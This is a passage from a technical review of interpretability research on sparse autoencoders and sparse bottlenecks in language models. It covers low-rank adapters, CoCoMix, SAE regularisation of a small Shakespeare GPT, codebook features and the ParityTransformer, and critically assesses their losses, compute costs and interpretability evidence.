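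How to interpret the result depends on where the adapters are. Adapters in layers after the SAE cannot change its input or which features are active. They only adapt the later layers to imperfect reconstructions. Adapters in earlier layers can change that input, bringing it closer to what the dictionary can express. But if the number of active features can vary, they can also improve the result just by activating more features. The MIT researchers who developed the method therefore put adapters before the SAE only when it was a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features at k.

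Their widest tests used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which a feature activates only above a learned threshold. Because the number of active features could vary, all the adapters were placed after the SAE. With 15 million tokens of training, they removed 30 to 55 per cent of the splice loss increase and left between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. Higher-rank adapters did better, and training had not converged when it stopped. The share removed was larger for sparser codes and for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. The adapters did not change the representation that the SAE decomposes, so in these cases a third to a half of the measured loss increase arose because later layers had not been trained on reconstructions.

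To compare directly with end-to-end training, the team trained its own SAEs on two billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 18,432 features and an L0 of 64. The original model's next-token loss was 2.476. The rank-64 adapters were in every layer, both before and after the SAE. The table shows how many hours of training each method needed for the spliced model to reach a given loss.

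| Next-token loss (nats) | TopK SAE with adapters | TopK SAE alone | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 12 | 59 | 37 |
| 2.59 | 12 | Not reached | 79 |
| 2.58 | 12 | Not reached | 148 |
| 2.57 | 12 | Not reached | 243 |

The speed-up therefore ranges from 3 to 20 times, depending on the target. Every row shows 12 hours with adapters because the first checkpoint tested had already passed all four targets. Even a partly trained dictionary did better with the adapted model than a fully trained one did with the original model. The adapted model reached a loss of about 2.55 after 107 hours, whereas the SAE alone had stopped between 2.59 and 2.60, so the adapters removed somewhat more than a third of the SAE's splice loss increase.

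On Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, the end-to-end SAE reached a lower loss than the adapters (2.67 against 2.70), although adapters were still 2 to 10 times faster to any loss that both methods reached. The large speed-ups also depend on comparing adapters with full end-to-end training. Karvonen also compared adapters with the short fine-tune of the SAE. The fine-tune reached a slightly lower loss in slightly less time than adapters throughout the model, and a much lower loss than adapters placed only after the SAE.

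Changing the model has a clearer advantage when several SAEs are in place. Each SAE receives activations that the previous ones have already distorted, so the errors compound. With five SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose to almost 10 nats, worse than predicting every token from its overall frequency. Training the adapters with all five in place reduced it to 2.94. With three SAEs, the adapters reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, below the 2.60 of a single SAE without adapters. They could not fully compensate for fifteen SAEs, where the loss was still 5.78.

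*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports better SAEBench results for Gemma-2-2B with adapters in all layers, and better steering (changing the model's output by altering a feature). With the SAE in place, the adapted model did better on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which are standard tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. The SAEBench result is the most relevant to joint training, because tests such as sparse probing depend on where features activate, and only the adapters before the SAE can change that. This is limited evidence that a model can usefully adapt to a fixed dictionary. However, the features then describe the adapted model, so anyone who wants to understand the original has to show that the two still compute things in the same way.

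The paper estimates that its method takes about one ten-millionth of the compute needed to train an SAE and a model together from scratch. The estimate divides Gemma's six trillion pretraining tokens by the 15 million used for the adapters, and then by the share of parameters the adapters train. This comparison is fair for someone who already has a model, but for a developer about to pretrain one anyway, the relevant figure is the compute the SAE adds to the run, which is far less than the full run takes.

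### Guiding a new model with another model's features

LoRA fine-tuning comes after nearly all of the model's learning, so the model has little opportunity to reorganise itself. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin et al., 2025) introduces a fixed dictionary much earlier. Its method, CoCoMix, uses the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small to guide the pretraining of a new and usually larger model.

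For each token of training text, the method first runs GPT-2 and its SAE to find the features that matter for the next token. It scores a feature by multiplying its coefficient, before the TopK step, by the gradient of GPT-2's next-token loss with respect to that coefficient. The highest-scoring features become labels. The new model has to predict these labels from its own activation at the same token, using a linear layer that outputs a number for every feature in the dictionary. Its training loss is

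L_next + λL_concept

where L_concept is the average cross-entropy over the chosen labels.

The predictions then feed back into the new model. CoCoMix keeps the largest of the predicted numbers, z, and compresses them into one vector:

ĉ = W · TopK(z) + b

This has the form of an SAE decoder, with W as the dictionary. The new model learns W, so it receives the identities of GPT-2's features but gives each its own vector. The vector ĉ takes an extra position in the sequence after the token's activation, and later layers can attend to both. Because the original activation continues alongside ĉ, this is not a spliced bottleneck. No loss requires the new model's activations to be sums of dictionary vectors.

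Tack and colleagues trained models of 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The largest matched ordinary pretraining with 21.5 per cent fewer tokens. Compared with ordinary pretraining, perplexity on the training distribution fell from 25.3 to 24.7 for the smallest model, from 16.3 to 15.9 for the middle one and from 14.3 to 13.9 for the largest. Each drop is a reduction in loss of between 0.02 and 0.03 nats. The largest model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests rose from 48.7 to 49.7 per cent.

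Training on 21.5 per cent fewer tokens does not necessarily save compute. CoCoMix's inserted vectors double the number of positions in every layer after the insertion, and GPT-2 and its SAE must also process the training text. Total compute falls only if compute per token rises by less than 27 per cent, and Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more computation than ordinary training. The extra computation does not explain the whole gain. A 69-million-parameter control model with a learned but contentless vector inserted at every token used comparable compute and did worse than CoCoMix.

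Other controls at this size test whether the sparse features matter. Training the new model to predict GPT-2's full activation, without an SAE, lowered performance. Predicting the features without inserting them helped a little, and inserting a vector without the prediction loss did almost nothing. These results suggest that the dictionary contributes something that the raw activations do not, perhaps because the choice of features filters out parts that are irrelevant to the next token. The 386-million-parameter version of the new model also filtered the features further, giving 5.8 per cent of them vectors of near-zero length in W.

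There is much less evidence on interpretability. When Tack and colleagues raised the predicted strength of a feature associated with website addresses, the new model began to write website addresses, as GPT-2 did when they raised the same feature in it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of examples. It shows that the inserted vector influences the output as expected, but not whether the rest of the model's activations are any easier to decompose.

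### When both sides have to move

Training only the model or only the dictionary can miss solutions that require both to change together. For example, the three colours from the first section share two numbers and cancel out when all are present in equal strength. Suppose the model could free a third number and give each colour a direction at right angles to the others. A frozen dictionary could not represent these directions, because its vectors lie in the old plane and its reconstruction would discard the third number. If both are trained, the model can separate the colours and the dictionary can learn their new directions. Training might still not find this solution, since using the third number for something else may reduce the next-token loss more.

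This is also why the overlapping gains that Karvonen found do not settle whether joint training is worthwhile. Those experiments applied one correction after another to a finished model. They suggest that briefly adjusting both the model and the dictionary would lower the splice loss little more than adjusting only one. But a model trained with the dictionary from early in pretraining could learn different representations, and 15 million tokens of adapter training, after six trillion of pretraining, can hardly produce such a change.

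Joint pretraining would also need a different objective. End-to-end SAEs and adapters both aim to reproduce the output of a finished model, which ties the result to something independent of the SAE. Joint pretraining has no finished model to match, so it has to rely on the next-token loss instead. Freezing the model also prevents the activation shrinkage described in the previous section and gives the dictionary a fixed target.

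CoCoMix comes closest to mutual adaptation here. GPT-2's SAE influences the new model, but the new model cannot change which features the SAE contains. Tack and colleagues suggest that future work learn the concepts during pretraining. In a simple attempt at this, one run added SAE losses to the training of a small GPT.

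## SAE losses added to the training of a small GPT

*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, which Peter Lai posted on the online forum LessWrong in early 2025, describes training a small GPT and a set of SAEs together from scratch. The SAE losses change the GPT's weights, and Lai calls the method SAE regularisation. Regularisation means adding a term to a training objective to steer a model towards weights with some desired property. Here, the desired property is that an SAE can decompose the model's activations well.

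### The model and the loss

The model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 4 layers and a residual stream only 64 dimensions wide. It reads and predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. It has five SAEs, one on the embeddings and one after each layer. The SAEs' target L0 during joint training is about 10.

The training loss is

L_total = L_next + (1/L) Σᵢ (λᵢ · Rᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the SAE's reconstruction error at position i, Sᵢ is its sparsity loss, ‖xᵢ‖ is the length of the activation and L is the number of layers in the sum. Both SAE losses come from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic report that used a squared error and an L1 penalty. Dividing by L keeps the total weight of the SAE losses from growing with the number of SAEs.

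The printed formula has no brackets, so λᵢ appears to multiply only the reconstruction error. But the post calls λᵢ the regularisation coefficient for the whole SAE, which suggests it may be meant to multiply both terms. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this. If λᵢ multiplies both terms, a smaller value weakens the SAE's influence on the model without changing the SAE's balance between accuracy and sparsity. If it multiplies only the reconstruction error, a smaller value also makes the SAE sparser and less accurate.

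Lai divides the reconstruction error by the activation's length, not its squared length, to stop the model from shrinking its activations, but this removes only part of the incentive to do so.

Each of the five SAE losses sends gradients back to the weights that produced its activation, so the embeddings receive gradients from all five, the first layer from four and the last layer from one. The weights that turn the final activation into a prediction receive gradients only from the next-token loss, unless they are shared with the embeddings, as in the original GPT-2.

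### The comparison

Lai trained ten pairs of models, adding the SAE losses for only one model in each pair. Both models trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. He then discarded the SAEs from the joint runs and trained new SAEs on both models with their weights frozen, using a range of settings. Each setting gives an L0 and a splice loss increase, and these points form a curve for each layer. The published curves are averages over the ten pairs.

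A reader asked Lai whether he had discarded the original SAEs because they had developed together with the model and might look more interpretable than they were. Lai replied that they were quite good, and that he had kept them in other experiments with gated SAEs, a design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. He used fresh SAEs here to show that the model's weights had changed. The post doesn't compare the original SAEs with the fresh ones, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by keeping the originals.

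Activation shrinkage is also an unlikely explanation for a better curve at equal L0. If a model had only made its activations smaller, its fresh SAEs could scale down their reconstructions to match, and the splice loss increase at a given L0 should stay about the same. Shrinkage could, however, make the losses printed during joint training look better.

### Results layer by layer

The fresh SAEs did better on the regularised models. At an L0 of about 50, the average splice loss increase was lower at all five positions. Across the ten pairs, the improvement was reliable at most positions but not at layer 3, where the regularised model usually did better but occasionally did worse. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* gives the sizes of these differences only in charts.

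The post doesn't explain why layer 3 was unreliable. One possible reason is that the training objective includes the five SAE losses only as a sum, so a run can lower the sum while the loss at one layer rises. The layers also share a residual stream, so a change that helps the SAE after layer 4 may make the activations after layer 3 harder to decompose.

A lower splice loss increase is better evidence than a lower reconstruction error, because reconstruction error barely changes when an SAE misses information that the model encodes at small magnitude. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction removes that information, so if the regularised models had mostly learned to encode information too faintly for the SAEs to capture, their splice loss increases should have gone up.

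The regularised models predicted the text slightly better than the ordinary ones before any splicing, so where their increase was smaller, it was not because they were worse models. A worse model can show a smaller increase because it uses less of the information that an SAE might erase. A model that ignored everything except the current character, for example, would predict just as well if an SAE erased the earlier ones. Where the increase was smaller, the regularised models also predicted the text better with the SAE in place.

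The improvement probably comes from the activations themselves. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, adapters placed after an SAE helped by training later layers on reconstructions. SAE regularisation doesn't do this, so the later layers first receive a reconstruction during the test. The two methods may therefore remove different parts of the loss, and combining them might remove more than either alone.

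However, an L0 of 50 is a lenient setting for a residual stream of width 64. A dictionary made of 64 perpendicular directions and their 64 opposites can rebuild any activation exactly with at most 64 active features, whether or not the directions mean anything. If it kept only the 50 directions with the most variance, it would lose just the 14 that vary least. A good reconstruction with 50 active features is therefore weak evidence that the model has organised its activations into a few readable parts. The low end of the curves, near the L0 of 10 used in joint training, is a much harder test. The post claims reliable improvement at most layers across the whole range of settings, but its summary chart uses an L0 of 50.

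### Replacing every layer at once

Lai also replaced the activations at all five positions in the same forward pass. He calls the resulting rise in next-token loss the compound cross-entropy loss increase and plots it against the total number of active features across all the SAEs. The regularised models did better on this measure overall.

This measure matters for circuit analysis, which tries to trace how features in one layer activate features in the next. An explanation in terms of features is complete only if the model still works when it computes with those features alone. Large models usually don't, and *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* adopted the same measure to show how much of the lost performance adapters could recover. In the small GPT, training with SAE losses also reduced compounding errors, even though the model never computed with a reconstruction during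 training.

### Why the lower next-token loss is weak evidence

The regularised models reached a slightly lower next-token loss than the ordinary ones. Lai suggests that the SAE losses may have reduced overfitting, so the result may not show that a model can generally be made more decomposable without losing performance.

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that don't help with new text. The Shakespeare corpus is so small that training passes over it several times, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising particular lines. Almost any constraint that makes memorising harder can then improve predictions on new text. Developers get this effect by making a model smaller, penalising large weights or stopping training early.

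The SAE losses can reduce overfitting enough to hide the harm they do to next-token prediction. Suppose they use up some of the model's capacity, which raises the next-token loss by 0.02 nats, but also prevent overfitting that would have added 0.03. The next-token loss is then 0.01 nats lower than it would be without them. If the same model trained on a corpus so large that it rarely saw a passage twice, there would be little overfitting to prevent, and most of the 0.02 nat increase would remain. Pretraining of large models is much closer to this case, and Lai says he does not know whether models trained on larger datasets would behave like his.

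A stronger test on the same corpus would tune the protection against overfitting separately for the ordinary models. Lai did not tune the training settings for either kind of model. He expected tuning to lower the losses slightly without changing the outcome. That may be right for the splice loss increases, but it is less reassuring for the next-token loss, where the difference was itself slight.

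### Large coefficients and extra compute

Lai chose coefficients that would make the effect of the SAE losses easy to see. He says that coefficients that are too large start to worsen the next-token loss, and he expects that ones that are too small hardly improve the SAEs. He thinks the best range lies in between, but he had not studied smaller coefficients because the experiments were tedious to configure. The results give only one point on the trade-off between decomposability and next-token loss. Measuring the interpretability tax would take runs at several coefficients, preferably on enough text to avoid overfitting.

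When a reader asked how much computation the SAEs add, Lai answered "quite a bit more" but gave no figure. The post warns that the method can be impractical unless decomposing the model is the main aim.

An ordinary transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights. An SAE with m dictionary vectors per dimension has about 2md², counting both encoder and decoder. An SAE with six vectors per dimension is therefore about as large as the layer, and most SAEs are wider than that. Braun and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a dictionary of 46,080 vectors, or 60 per dimension, which means about 71 million weights for one SAE. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, so Lai's arrangement would need thirteen SAEs. At that size, they would have about 920 million weights in total, more than seven times as many as the model.

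The compute for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights it passes through. Software that skips inactive features can greatly reduce the decoder's compute, but a standard encoder still has to calculate every coefficient to determine which features are active. A developer could save more compute by using narrower dictionaries, attaching SAEs to fewer layers or adding the SAE losses only near the end of training. Lai suggested trying GPT-2 small next, and thought this might require fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

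### What followed

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a larger version of it. One reader thought he might get access to a university computing cluster to try it on GPT-2 small, but this seems to have produced no results.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* contains the main published response. It lists two earlier works that train SAEs and models at the same time, one by Lai and Heimersheim and one by Lai and Huang, both dated 2024. The first is probably the forum post, since the paper credits it with the compound loss. According to the paper, both works found that joint training reduced the loss with SAEs inserted, but only in toy settings. It also describes the method as impractical for existing models because it requires training from scratch. Lai called the paper's low-rank adapters a more practical approach that he hoped to try. He said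 he had wanted to show that SAE regularisation was possible and to spark interest in it.

Later training logs uploaded by davidquarel, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, do not appear to come from tests of Lai's method, because they list a coefficient called "regularization" with the value "None". One set covers SAE training for a GPT with the same number of layers and width as Lai's, using a Shakespeare dataset. Another log covers a 12-layer GPT-2 and a large collection of educational web pages.

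Lai's next project, *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, posted about two months later, traces circuits in another 4-layer, width-64 model trained on Shakespeare, with about 216,000 parameters. It uses end-to-end SAEs at the same five positions and does not mention SAE regularisation. At an L0 of about 10, splicing in an SAE raised the loss by less than 0.05 nats at each layer. For a model this small, a better way of training the SAEs was enough to get sparse codes with little increase in loss, apparently without changing the model. Any future test of SAE regularisation should include end-to-end SAEs on an ordinary model as a baseline.

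The debugger did not solve compounding errors. To measure the effect of removing features from one layer, it replaces the activations at that layer only, then starts the next layer from the model's original activations. SAE regularisation might still help here, because its advantage remained when all the layers were replaced together.

The later project is also relevant to an assumption in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, that better SAE measurements mean a more interpretable model. Lai acknowledged that this may not be true, since a model could improve both L0 and splice loss by combining several concepts into one feature. He saw no sign of this when working with the features, but the post reports no interpretability scores.

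Most of the features in the debugger's circuits seemed to mean different things at different strengths. One responded to the word "my" when strongly active, but at medium strength it was more sensitive to words that began with "t" or contained "h". Another made no sense alone, because it was active both on words starting with "p" and on words with "l" as their second letter. Combined with a feature for words containing "l", it picked out the words with "l" as their second letter. These features came from SAEs with a low L0 and a small splice loss increase, so meeting both criteria doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret each feature on its own.

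## Codebook features, a sparse bottleneck fine-tuned into existing models

In Lai's later project, many SAE features meant different things at different strengths. Codebook features avoid this problem because their strength doesn't vary. Each dictionary vector, called a code, is either off or on at its full length, and the sum of the active codes replaces the original activation. Tamkin and colleagues introduced this early spliced bottleneck in 2023, at the same time as the first SAE papers on language models.

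"Codebook Features" inserts codebooks into pretrained language models and fine-tunes the weights and codes together, because this takes less compute than training from scratch. The training is joint, since the next-token loss updates both, but it starts after the model has done most of its learning.

### Choosing the codes

A codebook is a list of C codes, 10,000 by default, each with as many numbers as the activation it replaces. The method first computes the cosine similarity between the activation x and every code:

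sim(x, cᵢ) = (x · cᵢ) / (‖x‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

This is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The method then adds up the k most similar codes, without any coefficients:

x̂ = Σ cᵢ, over the k chosen codes

Tamkin and colleagues typically set k below 1 per cent of C. The codes serve as both encoder and decoder, so there is no separate encoder to train.

Suppose k = 2, the activation is (3, 4) and the codes are (2, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 3). Their similarities to the activation are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.998, so the method picks the last two and outputs their sum, (2, 7). The first two add up to (2, 4), which is much closer to the activation, but the method compares each code with the activation separately. Training therefore has to find codes that work when added together. An activation of (6, 8) has the same similarities and also becomes (2, 7), so the bottleneck discards the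 activation's length.

Because each code has a fixed strength, codes are less suited to graded qualities such as sentiment. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a model could use different codes for different degrees, or turn on several codes at once.

Each attention head has its own codebook, and each MLP layer has one for its whole output. An attention layer with 16 heads and k = 8 therefore has 128 active codes per token.

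### The loss

Fine-tuning minimises

L = L_next + λ · MSE(x̂, sg[x])

with λ = 1. MSE is the squared error averaged over the entries of the vector, and sg is the stop-gradient.

The reconstruction term is meant to control the length of the codes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a code can grow without changing how often the method chooses it. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes often did grow, which made training unstable. In the example above, the output (2, 7) misses the activation by (1, −3), so the reconstruction term raises the first number of both chosen codes and lowers the second.

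Without the stop-gradient, the same term would also pull the activation towards (2, 7). Tamkin and colleagues added the stop-gradient to protect the model's capabilities. They give no figures for runs without it, but removing it could plausibly harm those capabilities at λ = 1, since the model would have to match poor reconstructions at every codebook while also learning to predict text.

Codebook features therefore omit the commitment loss usual in vector quantisation. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), for example, lists that loss as part of training a version built around T5, an encoder–decoder text model. Without this loss, training pushes the model's activations closer to the codes only when doing so improves its predictions.

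### A test with known states

A dictionary of features learned from natural language is hard to judge because nobody knows the correct features. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also used a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and could move from each state to 10 others with equal probability. The transformer read each state as two separate digits, so it had to combine them to identify the machine's state.

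The transformer had four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. The table shows how often the states it generated followed the machine's rules. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Codebooks | k | Codes per codebook | Next-token loss (nats) | Valid transitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.179 | 96.77 |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.39 |
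| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.65 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.32 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.53 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.82 |

Adding codebooks to attention alone barely reduced the model's performance. When the MLPs had codebooks too, the model needed many more active codes to recover that performance. The number of codes per codebook also changes between rows, so the increase in k may not account for the whole improvement. At k = 128, there are as many active codes as numbers in the activation, so the representation is no longer very sparse.

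The loss understates the damage at k = 1, rising by only 0.09 nats although the share of invalid transitions grows from about 3 to 36 per cent. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15 nats, since it cannot predict which of the ten permitted states comes next.

Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless studied this k = 1 model most closely. In its last three MLP layers, they found codes that were each active on one particular state. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in that code's state 97.1 per cent of the time on average, a measure called precision. The researchers also searched for the most precise neuron for each state, setting its threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. These neurons had an average precision of 70.5 per cent.

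Other codes were active on a digit only when it followed a particular state. There are 686 such combinations of state and digit, far more than the 128 neurons the paper counts in an MLP layer, so the codebook had separated features that the neurons could only represent in superposition. The separation was cleanest early in the network. In later layers, several states often shared a code, usually states with similar next-token predictions. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next token.

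They also tested whether the model uses the codes by replacing the active state codes in the MLP layers with the codes for a different state. Across 500 random transitions, the predicted probabilities moved almost entirely to those of the substituted state. Substituting codes for a state plus a digit gave an even closer match. Changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect, so the model apparently stores the state in several MLP layers. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from a model that makes an invalid move more than a third of the time.

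### What the bottleneck costs in a language model

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with codebooks. They trained a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model. They trained Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. The baselines in the table are the same models fine-tuned on the same text without codebooks.

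| Text | Codebooks | Next-token loss (nats) | Increase | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | None | 1.57 | – | 59.27 |
| TinyStories | Attention, k = 8 | 1.66 | 0.09 | 57.91 |
| TinyStories | MLP, k = 100 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 59.47 |
| WikiText-103 | None | 2.41 | – | 50.52 |
| WikiText-103 | Attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 0.33 | 46.68 |
| WikiText-103 | Attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 0.14 | 48.44 |
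| WikiText-103 | MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 0.62 | 42.47 |
| WikiText-103 | MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 each | 2.57 | 0.16 | 48.46 |

Both codebook versions have a lower loss than the original TinyStories model, which had a loss of 1.82 before any fine-tuning, because they were trained further on the stories. The fairer baseline is therefore 1.57.

Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the same articles without codebooks, reached a loss of 2.72. Adding attention codebooks with k = 8 to the larger model therefore raised the loss by about as much as switching to a model less than half its size.

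The method in the last row puts codebooks on the MLPs but gives up most of the sparsity. It splits each MLP output of 1,024 numbers into 16 pieces, gives each piece its own codebook and turns on 64 codes in each. Each layer therefore has 1,024 active codes, as many as there are numbers in the output. If each codebook has the default 10,000 codes, the choice of active codes can carry almost 9,000 bits, compared with 804 for a single codebook with k = 100.

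In a summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues state that accuracy usually falls by less than 5 per cent even when the bottleneck cuts an activation's information by a factor of more than 100. Accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points in the Wikipedia model with k = 8, but the factor of 100 overstates the reduction for this model. That factor is consistent with comparing one 91-bit codebook with a vector of 1,024 numbers, whereas each head outputs only 64 numbers. At 16 bits each, these hold 1,024 bits, so the information per head falls by a factor of about 11.

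Codebooks also make the model larger and slower. The 410M model needs 384 of them to cover every attention head, and at 10,000 codes each they add about 246 million parameters, more than half the size of the model. It generated text 69 per cent more slowly with a straightforward implementation and 51 per cent more slowly with FAISS, a library that finds the most similar vectors without comparing all of them in full. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) criticise codebook features for this slowdown and for being incompatible with software written for ordinary transformers. Their alternative switches off all but the most relevant neurons and attention units during training, then removes the switching mechanism, leaving a standard transformer.

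### Freezing the language model

In an appendix to the codebook paper, Tamkin and colleagues report what happened when they removed parts of the training. These results are the most direct evidence on whether the model adapts to its dictionary. The table shows next-token accuracy for the language models and valid transitions for the state machine. All the runs in it have codebooks on the attention heads.

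| Training | TinyStories (%) | WikiText-103 (%) | State machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model and codebooks trained together | 57.91 | 46.16 | 96.39 |
| Model frozen, codebooks trained on the next-token loss | 47.08 | 31.22 | 58.48 |
| Model frozen, codebooks trained on reconstruction only | 51.73 | 28.35 | 43.44 |
| Randomly initialised model and codebooks trained together | 55.67 | 38.53 | 52.35 |

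On WikiText-103, the model without codebooks scored 50.52 per cent. Freezing it and training only the codebooks lowered the score by about 19 percentage points, and training the model as well recovered 15 of them. On the state machine, the frozen model with codebooks failed often, while the fine-tuned one almost matched the original. Most of the success of codebook features therefore depends on training the model along with the codebooks.

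This effect is much larger than the one Karvonen found with SAEs, where briefly fine-tuning the dictionary worked about as well as adapting the model. Differences between the settings could explain the gap. Karvonen corrected one SAE at a time, and its coefficients could vary with the input. Here, hundreds of codebooks introduce errors into the frozen model at once, and each code has a fixed strength.

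The exact sizes of these gaps are somewhat uncertain because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each version thoroughly. On TinyStories, codebooks trained for reconstruction beat codebooks trained directly on the next-token loss, which suggests that the next-token run went poorly. Some of the TinyStories gap may also come from learning from the stories, which a frozen model cannot do. The paper's main results for WikiText-103 list the fine-tuned model as the one that received the codebooks, so this problem should not arise there.

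As with low-rank adapters, the codes describe the adapted model, not the original, and the experiments do not show how much the two differ. Lai trained a fresh SAE on the adapted weights, but nobody did the same here after removing the codebooks. The model may therefore have become easier to decompose in general, or it may only have learned to work with these particular codes.

The last row of the table comes closest to training a model and its dictionary together from scratch. Its WikiText-103 result is weak evidence, because the run covered about 490 million tokens, far too few to replace Pythia's pretraining. The state machine result is more informative, since an ordinary model can learn that task from the machine's own output. With codebooks present from the start, 52 per cent of transitions were valid, compared with 96 per cent when the codebooks were added after pretraining. The pretrained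 version had two rounds of training, but the size of the gap still suggests that a hard bottleneck can interfere with learning a task, even if a model that already knows the task can adjust to it.

Unused codes may be part of the difficulty, because only chosen codes receive gradients. In the k = 1 state-machine model, each codebook had between 11 and 3,071 active codes out of 10,000. But starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy, so the surplus seems to help at some point in training, perhaps by making more codes available before the model comes to use only a few.

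### Steering with topic codes

To find codes that controlled the topic of a language model's text, Tamkin and colleagues picked out codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then read the passages and kept the codes that seemed to follow a topic. They steered the model by turning these codes on at every token of the prompt and the generated text. A topic code replaced only the least similar of the eight active codes in a codebook or, for stronger steering, copies of it replaced all eight. The table gives the percentage of the Wikipedia model's generated texts that mentioned the topic.

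| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Replacing just one code per codebook in the TinyStories model raised mentions of dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent and mentions of flowers from 0 to 90 per cent. The topic often appeared only many words later, where it suited the story. The published version by Tamkin and colleagues adds that codes could steer the gender of pronouns.

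The codes clearly influence what the model writes, but the scoring was lenient. A text counted as being about football if it contained a word such as "goal", "player" or "league", and a story about a boy who felt like a fireman counted as being about fire. Tamkin and colleagues note that the steered children's stories were often incoherent. The stronger intervention also adds eight copies of one code, which never happens in training, where a codebook normally adds eight different codes. This is much like strengthening a feature in an SAE. It shows that a code can push the model towards a topic, but not how much the code contributes in ordinary use.

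### How many codes are readable

Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons as detectors of simple patterns in Wikipedia text, such as years beginning with 2. The codes' average precision was more than 30 per cent higher. But the researchers first picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, from up to 3.84 million in the 384 codebooks, and then wrote a search pattern to match each one. The comparison therefore excluded codes with no simple meaning.

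The paper acknowledges a slight bias in favour of the codes, and argues that searching every neuron for the best competitor reduces it. That search finds the highest-scoring neuron for each chosen pattern, but it cannot correct for the choice of patterns. A fairer test would fix the patterns in advance and search both codes and neurons for the best match. The state-machine test is less exposed to this problem, since the list of states existed before anyone looked at the codes. Neurons are also an easy baseline, and the paper does not compare the codes with SAE features.

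The comparison therefore does not show what share of the codes a person could understand. Most codes in the one-layer model had a comprehensible meaning, but Tamkin and colleagues report that many in the 24-layer model looked uninterpretable at a glance. They leave open whether more effort or better training would help. Ferrao and colleagues also object that the evidence for interpretability is mainly qualitative.

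Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, measured consistency directly in an agent that learns to play a survival game from images. For each of the 512 codes in its codebook, they cut out the parts of the image most relevant to it and measured how similar those parts were. For most codes, the parts were little more similar than randomly chosen cut-outs, and only a handful of codes consistently corresponded to things like water, grass or stone.

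They argue that the training never required one code per object, because the system only had to rebuild the whole image from a combination of codes. The same argument applies to a language model with k = 8, where the next-token loss rewards a useful sum of codes whether or not each code makes sense alone. At k = 1, a single code has to represent a component's whole output, which may be why the state codes were so clean. The model also broke the machine's rules most often at k = 1.

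## Pretraining with a fixed sparse dictionary before every MLP

Codebooks increased the parameter count of a 410-million-parameter model by more than half, because the model has to store every code. Mack and colleagues avoid this with the ParityTransformer, a GPT-2-style language model that computes its dictionary vectors when it needs them. They put a sparse bottleneck on the input to every MLP, so the MLPs compute with sparse codes from the first step of pretraining.

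The dictionary vectors come from a formula and never change, so training is not joint because only the model learns. Mack and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that any large set of nearly perpendicular vectors will produce interpretable features if the model has to compute using only a few of them at a time. If that is right, the dictionary does not need to be learned, because a model trained from scratch can learn to represent its concepts along the directions it is given.

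### Computing a dictionary vector from its index

The model turns the binary digits of each feature's index into a vector of +1s and −1s. A fixed table called the seed matrix lists which digits determine each entry. The entry is −1 if an odd number of those digits are 1 (odd parity), and +1 otherwise. Dividing every entry by √d, where d is the number of entries, gives the vector a length of 1.

Here is a small case with four entries and three binary digits:

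| Entry | Digits to count | Index 5 (101) | Index 3 (011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | One 1, so − | No 1s, so + |
| 2 | Second | No 1s, so + | One 1, so − |
| 3 | Third | One 1, so − | One 1, so − |
| 4 | All three | Two 1s, so + | Two 1s, so + |

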